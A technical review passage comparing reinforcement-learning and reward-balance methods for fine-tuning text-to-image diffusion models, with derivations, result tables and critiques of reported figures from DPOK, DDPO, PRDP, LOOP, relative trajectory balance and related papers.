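AlignProp's large gain started from a score far below the 34.0 that Wu and colleagues reached with the same base model, and DRaFT-LV started 12 points lower than in their test. The gains for ReFL and DRTune, which started from strong results, are probably more representative. Kim and Sim also kept each method's original number of iterations, so the versions with RSA-FT used more computation. ImageReward rose from 0.79 to 0.90 for ReFL. For DRTune, the paper reports the improved score as 1.45 in its table and 0.90 in its text. The lower value is more plausible, since the much stronger Stable Diffusion XL reached only 1.21 with the same treatment.

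The gains almost disappeared on Stable Diffusion 3, where DRTune raised HPSv2.1 from 30.5 to 31.3 but lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 reached 31.9, but PickScore only returned to about its starting level, at 22.41. A small study with 17 annotators covered ReFL and DRTune on Stable Diffusion XL and 3. The versions with RSA-FT won 57% to 65% of comparisons on visual quality and 57% to 68% on fidelity to the prompt.

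## DPOK: policy gradients with a penalty for leaving the original model

Reward backpropagation requires a differentiable reward. A compressed file's size or a human judge's rating scores an image but gives no gradient with respect to its pixels. Policy gradient methods need only the score. They generate images, score them, and make the sampling steps that produced high-scoring images more likely. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), short for diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization, adds to this method a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model.

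### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task through states, actions and rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A diffusion sampler fits this scheme as follows:

- The state is the prompt c, the noise level t and the current latent x_t.
- The action is the next latent, x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the Gaussian Normal(μ_θ(x_t, t, c), s_t² I) from which the sampler draws that latent.
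- The reward is r(x₀, c) after the last step and zero before it.

The next state is the latent just drawn, so the only randomness is in the starting noise and the sampler's draws. A program can compute the probability of each step exactly, but not that of the finished image.

Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee used this scheme earlier in 2023 to make diffusion models work in fewer steps. Their reward came from a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) and Flow-GRPO still start from the same states and actions.

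### Deriving the gradient

The average reward for a prompt is an integral over trajectories:

J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) r(x₀, c) dx_{0:T}.

The weights θ appear only in the trajectory's probability, since a given image gets the same score whichever network produced it. Substituting ∇p = p ∇log p gives

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ], with t from 1 to T.

The density of the starting noise does not depend on θ, so it drops out. The reward enters as a plain number, and its derivative never appears. For a Gaussian step,

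∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = (∂μ_θ/∂θ)ᵀ (x_{t−1} − μ_θ) / s_t².

The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the noise the sampler added at that step. If the scores are centred on zero, the update shifts the predicted mean towards noise that preceded a good score and away from noise that preceded a bad one.

Each term in the sum involves a single network call on a recorded latent, so a program can sample without tracking gradients and store the latents. It then reruns the network one step at a time, adding each step's gradient to a running total and freeing the activations before the next. Activation memory stays at one step's worth for any T, and the decoder and reward model need no backward pass. Reward backpropagation with checkpointing also holds one step's activations at a time, so the policy gradient saves only the decoder's and reward model's activations by comparison. Using all 50 steps takes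 about as much computation as full backpropagation with checkpointing.

The memory saving disappears if a program adds up the log-probabilities and backpropagates through all of them at once. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that memory limits kept its policy gradient baseline to two denoising steps.

The main drawback is a noisy gradient. One score multiplies the random draws of all T steps, each with 16,384 numbers, though most of those draws had little effect on it. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(c) from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because E[∇ log p_θ] = ∇∫p_θ = 0, but a good baseline greatly reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. DPOK can also learn a value function, which predicts the final score from the partly denoised latent, and subtract that prediction. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised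 the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

Because generating images takes a lot of computation, DPOK takes five gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the images come from a slightly outdated model. DPOK corrects for this by weighting each term by the ratio of the denoising step's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio to within 0.0001 of 1, so moving it further on the same data doesn't improve the objective. Both techniques come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

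### A penalty that can be computed

Since nobody can compute the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, DPOK penalises the divergence between trajectories, which splits into two parts:

KL(trajectories) = KL(images) + E[KL(paths leading to a given image)].

The last term is never negative, so the trajectory divergence is an upper bound on the image divergence. The bound can be loose because two models that produce the same images by different paths have zero image divergence but positive trajectory divergence. The penalty therefore also discourages changes that don't affect the final images.

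Both models start from the same noise and use the same variances, which leaves a sum over steps:

KL(trajectories) = Σ_t E[KL_t], where KL_t = ‖μ_θ(x_t, t, c) − μ_base(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2 s_t²)

and the average runs over latents x_t from the tuned model. With LoRA switched off, the same network can supply μ_base, so the penalty requires an extra forward pass but no second copy of the weights.

DPOK maximises the average reward minus 1/β times this sum. In this notation, Fan and colleagues' settings correspond to β = 1,000 for single prompts and 10,000 for many prompts. Such large values are reasonable because trajectory divergences are also large. If every predicted mean moves by 5% of the step's noise level s_t, the sum over 50 steps and 16,384 numbers is about 1,000 nats. At β = 1,000, the resulting penalty cancels a gain of about one ImageReward point.

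The weights affect the penalty both by changing the means at a given latent and by changing which latents the sampler reaches. The exact gradient of the penalty therefore has two sums:

Σ_t E[∇KL_t] + Σ_t E[KL_t · Σ_{t′>t} ∇ log p_θ(x_{t′−1} | x_{t′}, c)].

DPOK drops the sum on the right, which treats divergence at later steps as a negative reward for the earlier steps that led there. Without it, the penalty discourages each step from departing from the base model but doesn't account for whether that step leads to latents where the fine-tuned and base models differ more. Fan and colleagues dropped the sum to save computation and found that training worked well, but did not report a comparison with the full gradient. The missing sum is generally not zero at the reward-tilted distribution, so DPOK would not converge to that distribution even with unlimited training.

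### The experiments of 2023

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, using ImageReward as the reward. They trained a separate model for each of four short prompts, which asked for a green rabbit (to test colour), four wolves in a park (to test counting), a cat with a dog, and a dog on the moon. Each run generated 20,000 images and took 10,000 gradient steps.

The researchers compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the base model, using a reward-weighted denoising loss and a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions. DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score on all four prompts. Supervised fine-tuning often over-saturated the colours, and on some prompts its aesthetic score fell below the base model's. Eight human raters also compared 40 images per prompt from each model, in sets of four with matching random seeds. On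 average, they preferred DPOK for both fidelity to the prompt and image quality. DPOK's training kept generating and scoring new images as the model improved, whereas the supervised training used only the base model's images.

A fifth prompt, "Four roses", is also the name of a whiskey, and the base model mostly drew whiskey-related images. Training raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12, and the model then drew flowers.

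Gains were smaller with many prompts. Training on 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55. Training on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators, raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. Aesthetic scores rose by 0.04 in both cases. Both runs used the value function and 50,000 images each, which is about 480 images per MS-COCO caption and 270 per DrawBench prompt. The single-prompt runs used 20,000 images for one prompt. The scores come from the training prompts, so they don't measure generalisation.

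The evidence for the penalty itself comes from one prompt. When the model was fine-tuned without the penalty, the green rabbits it generated could have over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Fan and colleagues did not report diversity or GPU memory use.

### DDPO: the same gradient without the penalty

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) developed DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) at the same time as DPOK, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. DDPO uses the same gradient, correction ratio and clipping range as DPOK but no KL penalty. Instead of using a value function, it normalises new scores with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. It also computes μ_θ from the guided noise prediction. In tests with a related method, training on the prompted prediction alone worsened performance after the first round, probably because the guidance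 scale no longer suited the changed network.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 398 prompts, and 50,000 images took about four hours on a pod of Google TPUv4 chips. Some of their rewards had no usable derivative, including the size of the image after JPEG compression and a score from comparing the prompt with a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. The LLaVA reward improved images even for prompts the base model never got right, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", because the generator learned from easier prompts in the same run. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to favor that style.

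Over-optimisation was easy to find. A reward for images that compress badly eventually produced pure noise. When the reward depended on LLaVA confirming the number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated. They cited research on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping. Later research, such as *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024), focused on the loss of variety under DDPO.

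Black and colleagues also trained one DDPO model on DPOK's four main prompts, again with Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA and ImageReward. After 20,000 images it scored higher than DPOK's published results on every prompt. This is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the learning rate was 30 times higher and the score normalisation was different. On the wolves prompt, the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 images, a sign of over-optimisation.

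### From hundreds of prompts to millions

Users write far more varied prompts than these early runs covered. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts and found that it made the generator worse. They attributed this to the score normalisation. Each prompt came up only about five times during training, too few for a reliable average, so DDPO used the average over all prompts in the batch instead. Even the best image for a hard prompt can then get a negative weight, and a poor image for an easy prompt can get a positive one. DDPO also became unstable when trained on just 45 prompts without per-prompt normalisation.

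Their alternative, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), replaces the policy gradient with a regression. For trajectories a and b generated from the same prompt, define

R(a) = log p_θ(a | c) − log p_base(a | c).

The loss is then

[R(a) − R(b) − β (r(a) − r(b))]².

PRDP's loss comes from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution over trajectories, in which R(a) = β r(a) − log Z(c). Subtracting the equation for one member of a pair from the equation for the other cancels the intractable Z(c), so the loss is zero for every pair exactly when the generator matches that distribution. The subtraction also cancels the difficulty of the prompt. PRDP keeps generating new images during training and clips each step's change in log-probability. Without clipping, training was unstable even on 45 prompts.

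The table shows average HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on HPSv2.

| Training prompts | Evaluated on | Base model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Training prompts | 0.286 | 0.340 | 0.347 |
| Over 100,000 | Training prompts | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.318 |
| Over 100,000 | Unseen photo prompts | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.316 |

In the large runs, PRDP and DDPO differed in how they sampled prompts as well as in their loss. PRDP drew 8 images for each of 64 prompts per round, while DDPO drew 512 prompts, so a DDPO round rarely included several images of the same prompt to compare.

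Deng and colleagues also tested a strong penalty, training on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, with 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO and PRDP with β = 10 both ended up producing similar images for every animal. With the stronger penalty of β = 0.1, PRDP raised the aesthetic score and still drew the right animals. The published code averages R over the 50 steps, so the effective values are 50 times larger. The runs in the table used β above 30,000. Even allowing for HPSv2's narrow range of scores, their penalty was thousands of times weaker, so it can hardly explain PRDP's stability.

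Policy gradients can also work at this scale. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million user prompts. They normalised scores only within each batch, the practice that Deng and colleagues blamed for DDPO's failure, but each batch held 2,048 images, four times as many as in Deng and colleagues' runs, which gives a steadier average. They replaced the KL penalty with an ordinary denoising loss on captioned images. To save computation, they trained on 5 randomly chosen denoising steps out of 50 in each round. They trained every method in the table on ImageReward scores, using 128 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, until its reward levelled off.

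| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 |

Human raters preferred the policy gradient model to the base model 80.3% of the time and ranked it first among five fine-tuning methods. ReFL came fourth despite its much higher ImageReward score, and some of its images were full of fine, noisy detail. Zhang and colleagues suspect that using the reward gradient directly makes reward hacking more likely. But training until the reward levels off also makes hacking more likely, so the raters might have ranked an earlier ReFL checkpoint higher.

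Zhang and colleagues also measured variety in the people depicted. Their measure is the distance between the shares of four skin-tone groups in a batch of images and equal shares, so 0 means an even mix and 0.87 means that everyone falls into one group. Training on ImageReward alone raised this distance from 0.567 to 0.659. A policy gradient can use the measure as a reward, even though it depends on a classifier's yes-or-no decisions. When they added it, along with a reward for including the requested objects, the distance fell to 0.499. The ImageReward score was 0.701, compared with 0.783 for training on ImageReward alone.

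### Several images per prompt

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, went back to PPO and changed the baseline. Their method, LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), generates K images per prompt in each round. From each image's score it subtracts the average score of the other K − 1:

advantage of image i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

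The current model generates all K images, whereas DDPO's running average includes scores from earlier versions of the model. The baseline also needs no earlier scores for a prompt, so a prompt can appear just once in training.

After disappointing results with LoRA, Gupta and colleagues trained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2's denoiser on eight A100s. Their main rewards came from T2I-CompBench, which automatically checks whether objects have the requested colours, shapes and positions. On unseen prompts, LOOP with K = 4 scored 0.786 for colour, compared with 0.682 for DDPO and 0.507 for the base model. For shape, the scores were 0.668, 0.566 and 0.422. With K = 2, LOOP did about as well as DDPO.

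These comparisons hold the number of prompts constant, so LOOP with K = 4 uses four times as many images. Running time increased with K, and DDPO was always fastest. Peak GPU memory was similar for all versions and rose only modestly with K, as expected when a program can process images and denoising steps one after another. The paper's proof that LOOP reduces variance overstates the benefit, because it divides the variance by K² when averaging K independent estimates divides it only by K.

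Gupta and colleagues say a drawback of PPO is that it needs memory for three models: the current generator, its previous version and the reward model. PPO can avoid keeping the previous version in memory, because a program can record that version's step probabilities during sampling. DPOK's KL penalty requires the base model's predictions, but LOOP has no KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues justify leaving it out partly by citing Black and colleagues as having shown that the penalty makes no difference, but the DDPO paper contains no controlled test of this.

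LOOP nevertheless preserved more variety than DDPO. After training on the aesthetic predictor, Gupta and colleagues measured CLIP distances between images for four animal prompts. DDPO had the lowest diversity on all four, while LOOP with K = 4 had the highest reward and high diversity. The comparison covers only the tuned models, so it doesn't show how much variety LOOP lost compared with the base model.

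## Relative trajectory balance: training to sample a reward-weighted distribution

DDPO and LOOP have no KL penalty, and DPOK does not reach the reward-tilted distribution because the gradient of its penalty is incomplete. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) derives from this distribution a loss, called relative trajectory balance (RTB), that is zero when the generator samples from it. Like a policy gradient, RTB needs the reward's value but not its derivative.

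The idea comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and learn to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for the object with the highest reward. Another GFlowNet method, DAG (Diffusion Alignment with GFlowNet), also fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on black-box rewards. *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (2025) describes DAG's aim as generating high-reward images with relatively high probability, without directly maximising the reward.

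### A condition on every trajectory

There are two ways to write the probability of a trajectory. One follows the sampler and multiplies the probabilities of its steps. The other starts from the finished image and asks how likely the noising process q is to turn it into the earlier, noisier latents. For a well-trained base model the two agree:

p_base(x_{0:T} | c) = p_base(x₀ | c) · q(x_{1:T} | x₀).

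A generator that samples the reward-tilted distribution, and reaches each image by the same kind of path, should satisfy

Z(c) · p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) = p_base(x₀ | c) · exp(β r(x₀, c)) · q(x_{1:T} | x₀).

Neither equation is usable alone, because nobody can compute p_base(x₀ | c). Dividing the second by the first removes it, along with the noising process:

Z(c) · p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) / p_base(x_{0:T} | c) = exp(β r(x₀, c)).

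This is the balance condition. Everything on the left except Z(c) is a product of Gaussian probabilities that a program can compute.

If the condition holds for every trajectory, the generator samples the reward-tilted distribution. To see this, multiply both sides by p_base(x_{0:T} | c) and integrate over all trajectories that end in the same image x₀. The reward depends only on x₀, so it comes out of the integral, leaving

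Z(c) · p_θ(x₀ | c) = p_base(x₀ | c) · exp(β r(x₀, c)).

Integrating over all images then gives Z(c) as the average of exp(βr) under the base model, which is the normalising constant of the tilted distribution. This derivation doesn't require evaluating the probability of a finished image. It also holds for an imperfect base model, since it doesn't use the noising process.

In practice a generator can satisfy the condition only approximately, for two reasons. First, tilting favors starting noises that tend to lead to high-reward images, but the generator always draws x_T from the same standard normal distribution. This error should be small in a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, because the later draws remove most of the influence of x_T. Second, the ideal denoising steps are not exactly Gaussian, though they come closer as the steps get smaller. Correct sampling is therefore guaranteed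 only in the limit of many small steps, while Stable Diffusion usually takes 50.

### From the condition to a loss

Write R for the log-ratio log p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) − log p_base(x_{0:T} | c), the same quantity that PRDP uses. Taking logarithms of the balance condition and squaring the mismatch gives the loss for one trajectory:

L = [log Z(c) + R − β r(x₀, c)]².

The density of the starting noise cancels in R. The remaining terms have a simple form when both models use the same step variances s_t². Let ξ_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_base)/s_t be the noise that the base model would have had to draw to make the step, and let δ_t = (μ_θ − μ_base)/s_t be the shift that training has introduced. Then

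R = Σ_t (δ_t · ξ_t − ‖δ_t‖²/2).

The constant Z(c) is still unknown, since averaging exp(βr) accurately would take very many images from the base model. RTB treats log Z as another trainable number and fits it by gradient descent along with the generator. With many prompts, a network has to predict log Z from the prompt. At the start of training, the generator and the base model are identical and R is zero, so log Z first moves towards the average of βr. After that, it acts much like the baseline in a policy gradient, in that training makes images that score above it more likely and images that score below it less likely.

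A second version of the loss does without the trained constant. For a fixed generator and K trajectories from one prompt, the value of log Z that minimises the average loss is the mean of βr − R. Substituting that mean leaves

L_var = the variance of (β r_i − R_i) over the K trajectories.

The variance is zero when βr − R is the same number for all K trajectories, and that number is then log Z. With K = 2, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two values, so this version is PRDP's loss up to a constant factor. Relative trajectory balance comes from GFlowNets and PRDP from preference optimisation, but they use nearly the same regression. The variance version needs several images per prompt in each batch, while the version with a trained constant can use one.

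### How it relates to a penalised policy gradient

The gradient of the RTB loss with respect to the generator's weights is

∇L = 2 [log Z(c) + R − β r(x₀, c)] · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).

Suppose that the current generator produced the trajectories. On average, log Z then contributes nothing, for the same reason that a baseline contributes nothing to a policy gradient. What remains is −2β times the gradient of

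E[r(x₀, c)] − (1/β) · KL(trajectories).

When RTB trains on the generator's own images, it follows the ordinary policy gradient for reward minus a KL penalty. It uses the full gradient of the penalty, including the sum that DPOK drops. The two methods still have the same objective, so they probably make similar trade-offs between reward and diversity.

The complete gradient is noisier. On the generator's own trajectories, R fluctuates around its mean with a standard deviation of roughly √(Σ‖δ_t‖²), which is about 45 at the trajectory divergence of 1,000 nats from the DPOK example. At β = 0.1, raising the ImageReward score from −2 to 2 increases βr by only 0.4. For small β, the reward signal is therefore detectable only while the generator stays very close to the base model, or after averaging over very many images.

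### Learning from other trajectories

DPOK and DDPO can reuse a batch for only a few updates, because their correction for outdated images becomes unreliable once the generator has changed a lot. RTB needs no such correction, because its loss should be zero on every trajectory, whatever produced it. It can therefore train off-policy, meaning on trajectories the current generator didn't produce.

RTB can train on trajectories that the current model didn't sample, which is useful when good images are rare. If the base model draws a green rabbit once in 200 attempts, a policy gradient run produces few successes and uses each one only briefly. An RTB run can keep the successful trajectories in a replay buffer and reuse them throughout training. The buffer takes little storage because it holds only the latents and their scores. Training can also use trajectories sampled with extra noise, to explore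 more widely, or trajectories made by noising a good image step by step and reversing the sequence.

The choice of training trajectories still matters unless the loss reaches zero everywhere. A real generator leaves some error, and the trajectories determine where that error is small. A model trained on a buffer full of high-scoring images learns little about the mediocre ones that the reward-tilted distribution should still contain.

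### Saving memory

Backpropagating through all 50 terms of R at once would require storing the activations of 50 network calls, the same problem as in full reward backpropagation. Venkatraman and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. Both use the fact that ∇L is a single number multiplied by a sum over steps, and that the number can be computed without storing activations.

One way to save memory is to differentiate only a random subset of the steps. The program adds up all 50 terms of R without tracking gradients, then computes ∇ log p_θ for 8 steps drawn at random. Multiplying the sum of those 8 gradients by 50/8 gives the right gradient on average, with some extra noise. Activation memory falls to 16% of what all 50 steps would need. Unlike DRaFT-K, this method doesn't consistently favor late steps, because the subset changes at random.

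The other way is to accumulate the gradient over small batches of steps, much as a policy gradient program does one step at a time. This gives the exact gradient for all 50 steps, and peak memory use depends only on the number of steps per batch.

The main experiments used the 8-step subset rather than the batched accumulation. The subset also saves time. If a forward pass takes 1 unit and a backward pass takes 2, an update takes 50 units for sampling, 50 for the base model's predictions and 24 for the differentiated steps, 124 in all. Differentiating every step would take 250.

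The paper's code repository, *diffusion finetuning*, builds on DPOK's code. Its example commands use the same batch sizes for RTB and DPOK, 8 for training and 10 for generating images, which suggests that the two methods need similar amounts of memory.

### The green rabbit

Venkatraman and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with a single A100, using one random seed per prompt. They measured diversity as the average CLIP distance among 100 images. They varied the strength of the reward in both relative trajectory balance and DPOK for "A green colored rabbit", nearly the same prompt that Fan and colleagues used to test DPOK. The table gives the base model and the two settings that ended closest together. For DPOK, the reward weight β is the published weight of 10 divided by the KL weight of 0.01 in the repository's command.

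| Model | Published setting | Reward weight β | ImageReward | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0 | −0.113 | 0.597 (doubtful) |
| DPOK | reward weight 10 | 1,000 | 1.492 | 0.0760 |
| RTB | β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.525 | 0.0721 |

RTB scored 0.033 higher than DPOK, but DPOK's images were slightly more varied. If scores among the images have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 100 images has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the methods, even before counting variation between training runs. The two results are best read as nearby points on the same tradeoff between reward and diversity, and a user could shift the balance in either method by changing the strength of the reward. The results give no evidence that RTB preserves more variety at the same reward.

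It is harder to establish how much variety training destroyed. The reported diversity fell by 88%, from 0.597 to about 0.07, but the starting value is implausibly high for CLIP distances between images of one prompt. In a later study with the same kind of measurement, Stable Diffusion 3 scored between 0.14 and 0.24 on four prompts, and a generator of human faces with no prompt reached 0.36.

Two mistakes might have produced such a number, though neither is established. The repository's evaluation scripts print the average cosine similarity, which must be subtracted from one to give a distance. If someone forgot the subtraction for the base model, its actual diversity would be 0.403, which is still high. The repository also has separate scripts for CLIP and for DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. Someone could have put a DINO value in the CLIP column, where it would not be comparable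 with the rest. The comparison between RTB and DPOK doesn't depend on this number.

### Is the sampling unbiased?

Venkatraman and colleagues present RTB as an unbiased way to sample the reward-tilted distribution, and their own table allows a rough test. The mean score under that distribution depends on β in a simple way:

d/dβ E_{p*}[r] = Var_{p*}[r].

If all scores lie between −2 and 2, their variance is at most 4, which occurs when half the images for a prompt score −2 and half score 2. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 can therefore raise the mean score by at most 0.04. With a more typical standard deviation of 0.5, the mean would rise by 0.0025, and nobody could tell the tuned model from the base model.

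For RTB at β = 0.01, the table reports an increase from −0.113 to 0.485. This gain of 0.598 is fifteen times the maximum for that β, and would require a β of at least 0.15 even if the base model's scores were split between the two extremes. The gain at β = 0.1, from −0.113 to 1.525, would require a β of at least 0.53.

An undocumented scale factor could explain both gains. The paper mentions no scaling besides β. In the repository, the function that computes ImageReward subtracts the reward model's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which produces the usual scale of scores. The repository also contains a two-dimensional test problem, in which the base model samples 25 Gaussian clusters and the reward leaves only nine of them. The loss for that problem multiplies the log-reward only by β. Any hidden factor for Stable Diffusion would have to be elsewhere in the training code.

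It need not involve the reward. Dividing R by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that constant. PRDP's published code averages R over the 50 steps. Doing the same in RTB would change the two settings to β = 0.5 and β = 5, large enough to allow both gains. Also averaging over the 16,384 numbers in each latent would make β far larger.

Alternatively, training may not have converged. At the start R is zero, so only the reward drives the updates. An optimiser such as Adam rescales gradients to a similar size, so a small β barely slows the generator. The run could overshoot its target, and noise in R could then prevent the penalty from correcting this.

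The available evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations. Under either one, the trained model does not sample the base distribution reweighted by exp(0.01r), so the experiment does not confirm the theoretical guarantee for Stable Diffusion. The comparison with DPOK supports this conclusion, because the two methods have the same kind of objective and ended at almost the same point although their nominal values of β differ by a factor of 10,000. At least one was either far from its optimum or used a β very different from the published one. Scores and diversity alone are not enough to resolve the question. A direct test would draw a large sample from the base model, weight each image by exp(βr), and compare the weighted mean score with the tuned model's mean score. This would be easy to run for β = 0.01 because the weights are nearly equal.

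### Tilting the starting noise instead

RTB needs a sampler that makes a random draw at each step, but Stable Diffusion 3 draws only the starting noise at random. *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the image generator unchanged and trains a second diffusion model to produce the generator's starting noise.

Write x₀ = f(z, c) for the image that the frozen generator makes from noise z and prompt c. Normally z comes from a standard normal distribution N(z). The second model learns to sample z with probability proportional to

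N(z) · exp(β r(f(z, c), c)).

Feeding such noise to the generator produces the reward-tilted distribution exactly. The probability of any set of images is the integral of the density of this noise over every z that produces an image in the set. All z that produce the same image have the same reward, so the tilt multiplies each image's original probability by exp(βr) and divides it by Z(c). The generator does not have to be invertible, and the program never has to compute an image's probability.

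The noise sampler starts from its own random vector and refines it into z over 25 steps. It trains on the trajectory balance loss, the GFlowNet loss from which RTB derives:

[log Z(c) + log p_φ(trajectory) − log N(z) − β r(f(z, c), c) − log q(trajectory | z)]².

Here p_φ is the noise sampler and q is a fixed noising process. The noise sampler has no pretrained counterpart with the right distribution, so q does not cancel, but the program can still compute every term. Training also uses a replay buffer.

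The same construction also leads to RTB. A stochastic sampler's image is a function of the starting noise and the T later noise draws. If a second model picks those later draws one after another, each with mean δ_t instead of zero, its trajectory balance loss becomes the RTB loss. RTB therefore changes the later draws but not the starting noise, whereas the sampler for Stable Diffusion 3 changes the starting noise.

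The method saves memory mainly because it doesn't backpropagate through Stable Diffusion 3, its decoder or the reward model. These only run forwards, so their activations can be discarded as soon as the next layer has used them. Each new training example still requires generating a complete image, and the sampler adds 25 network calls each time a user generates an image. To avoid this overhead, Venkatraman and colleagues trained one-step copies of some of their samplers. On small images of cars, the copy did slightly better than the original sampler, with a Fréchet inception distance of 33.9 versus 38.7 (lower is better).

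The method was tested on four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward and β = 30. The arrows run from the base model to the version with the trained noise sampler.

| Prompt | ImageReward | CLIP diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog | 0.50 → 1.23 | 0.14 → 0.09 |
| A cat riding a llama | 0.79 → 1.53 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| A quiet village disrupted by a meteor strike | 0.65 → 0.94 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| A human with a horse face and one with a wolf face | 1.22 → 0.94 (probably an error) | 0.20 → 0.20 |
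| Published average | 0.791 → 1.27 | 0.19 → 0.16 |

The third and fourth prompts are listed with the same reward after training, and their rewards also match in the comparison with guidance described below. The four rewards after training average 1.16, not the published 1.27. If the published average is right, the fourth prompt's reward should be about 1.38, which would mean it rose instead of falling. The mean reward on the first three prompts, which doesn't depend on this guess, rose from 0.65 to 1.23.

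As a baseline, Venkatraman and colleagues tuned the guidance scale separately for each prompt. This raised the average reward only to 0.84 and reduced diversity to 0.17. The noise sampler increased the reward by about ten times as much, with a slightly larger loss of diversity. That loss was uneven, and images of the cat and dog lost more than a third of their diversity.

These results are hard to reconcile with accurate sampling at β = 30. A gap of 0.1 between two images' scores then changes their relative odds by a factor of 20, so the reward-tilted distribution should put nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring images the base model can make for the prompt. Either the base model's scores varied little on these prompts, or the sampler stopped well short of its target and so kept more variety.

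Venkatraman and colleagues also chose the prompts to be difficult for Stable Diffusion 3 but still within ImageReward's ability to evaluate. They say that on most prompts the generator is the stronger of the two models. Some of the gain may therefore not carry over to ordinary use without a better reward model.

The same study used face generators that take no text, and ImageReward scored how well each face fit a caption such as "An old man". With StyleGAN3 as the generator, the average reward rose from −1.52 to 1.23 and CLIP diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The task requires some loss of diversity, since a correct sampler for "An old man" has to stop producing children and young women.

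A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, compared the noise sampler with Adjoint Matching, which uses the reward gradient. Both methods steered the same flow model towards a target class. The noise sampler trained in about 5 hours on an A100, compared with 12 for Adjoint Matching, but its images were worse, with an average Fréchet inception distance of 34.3 compared with 19.5. Adjoint Matching also achieved a higher reward, with a mean log-probability of −3.09 for the target class compared with −3.35.

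## Adjoint Matching: reward fine-tuning as a control problem

Relative trajectory balance and the trained noise sampler learn only from an image's score. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) aims for the same reward-tilted distribution but also uses the reward gradient. It treats fine-tuning as an optimal control problem, which means steering a system over time to minimize a chosen quantity.

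### Steering the sampler

Take a rectified flow, with t = 1 for pure noise and t = 0 for the image, and let its sampler add some noise at each step of length h. Fine-tuning adds a steering term u:

z_{t−h} = z_t + h [b(z_t, t) + σ(t) u(z_t, t)] + √h σ(t) ξ_t.

Here b is the base model's own drift, ξ_t is a standard normal draw and σ(t) sets the amount of noise. Before training, u is zero. Training maximises

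E[β r(x₀) − Σ_t (h/2) ‖u(z_t, t)‖²].

The second term penalizes steering. It equals the KL divergence between trajectories, so it is the same penalty as DPOK's, written in different notation. Adjoint Matching differs from DPOK in its noise schedule and in how it computes the update.

### Why the starting noise causes bias

As with relative trajectory balance, training can change every step but not the starting noise z₁. The best it can do is to tilt the images separately for each starting noise:

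p*(x₀ | z₁) = p_base(x₀ | z₁) · exp(β r(x₀)) / Z(z₁).

Z(z₁) is the average of exp(βr) over the images the base model makes from the starting noise z₁. When those images tend to have high rewards, Z(z₁) is large, which cancels part of the advantage they should have.

Suppose half the base model's images score 1, the other half score 0, and β = 1. The reward-tilted distribution then contains 73% good images. If half the starting noises lead to a good image 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, optimal steering raises these rates to 92% and 40%, so only 66% of images are good overall. If the starting noise completely determines the image, the share stays at 50%.

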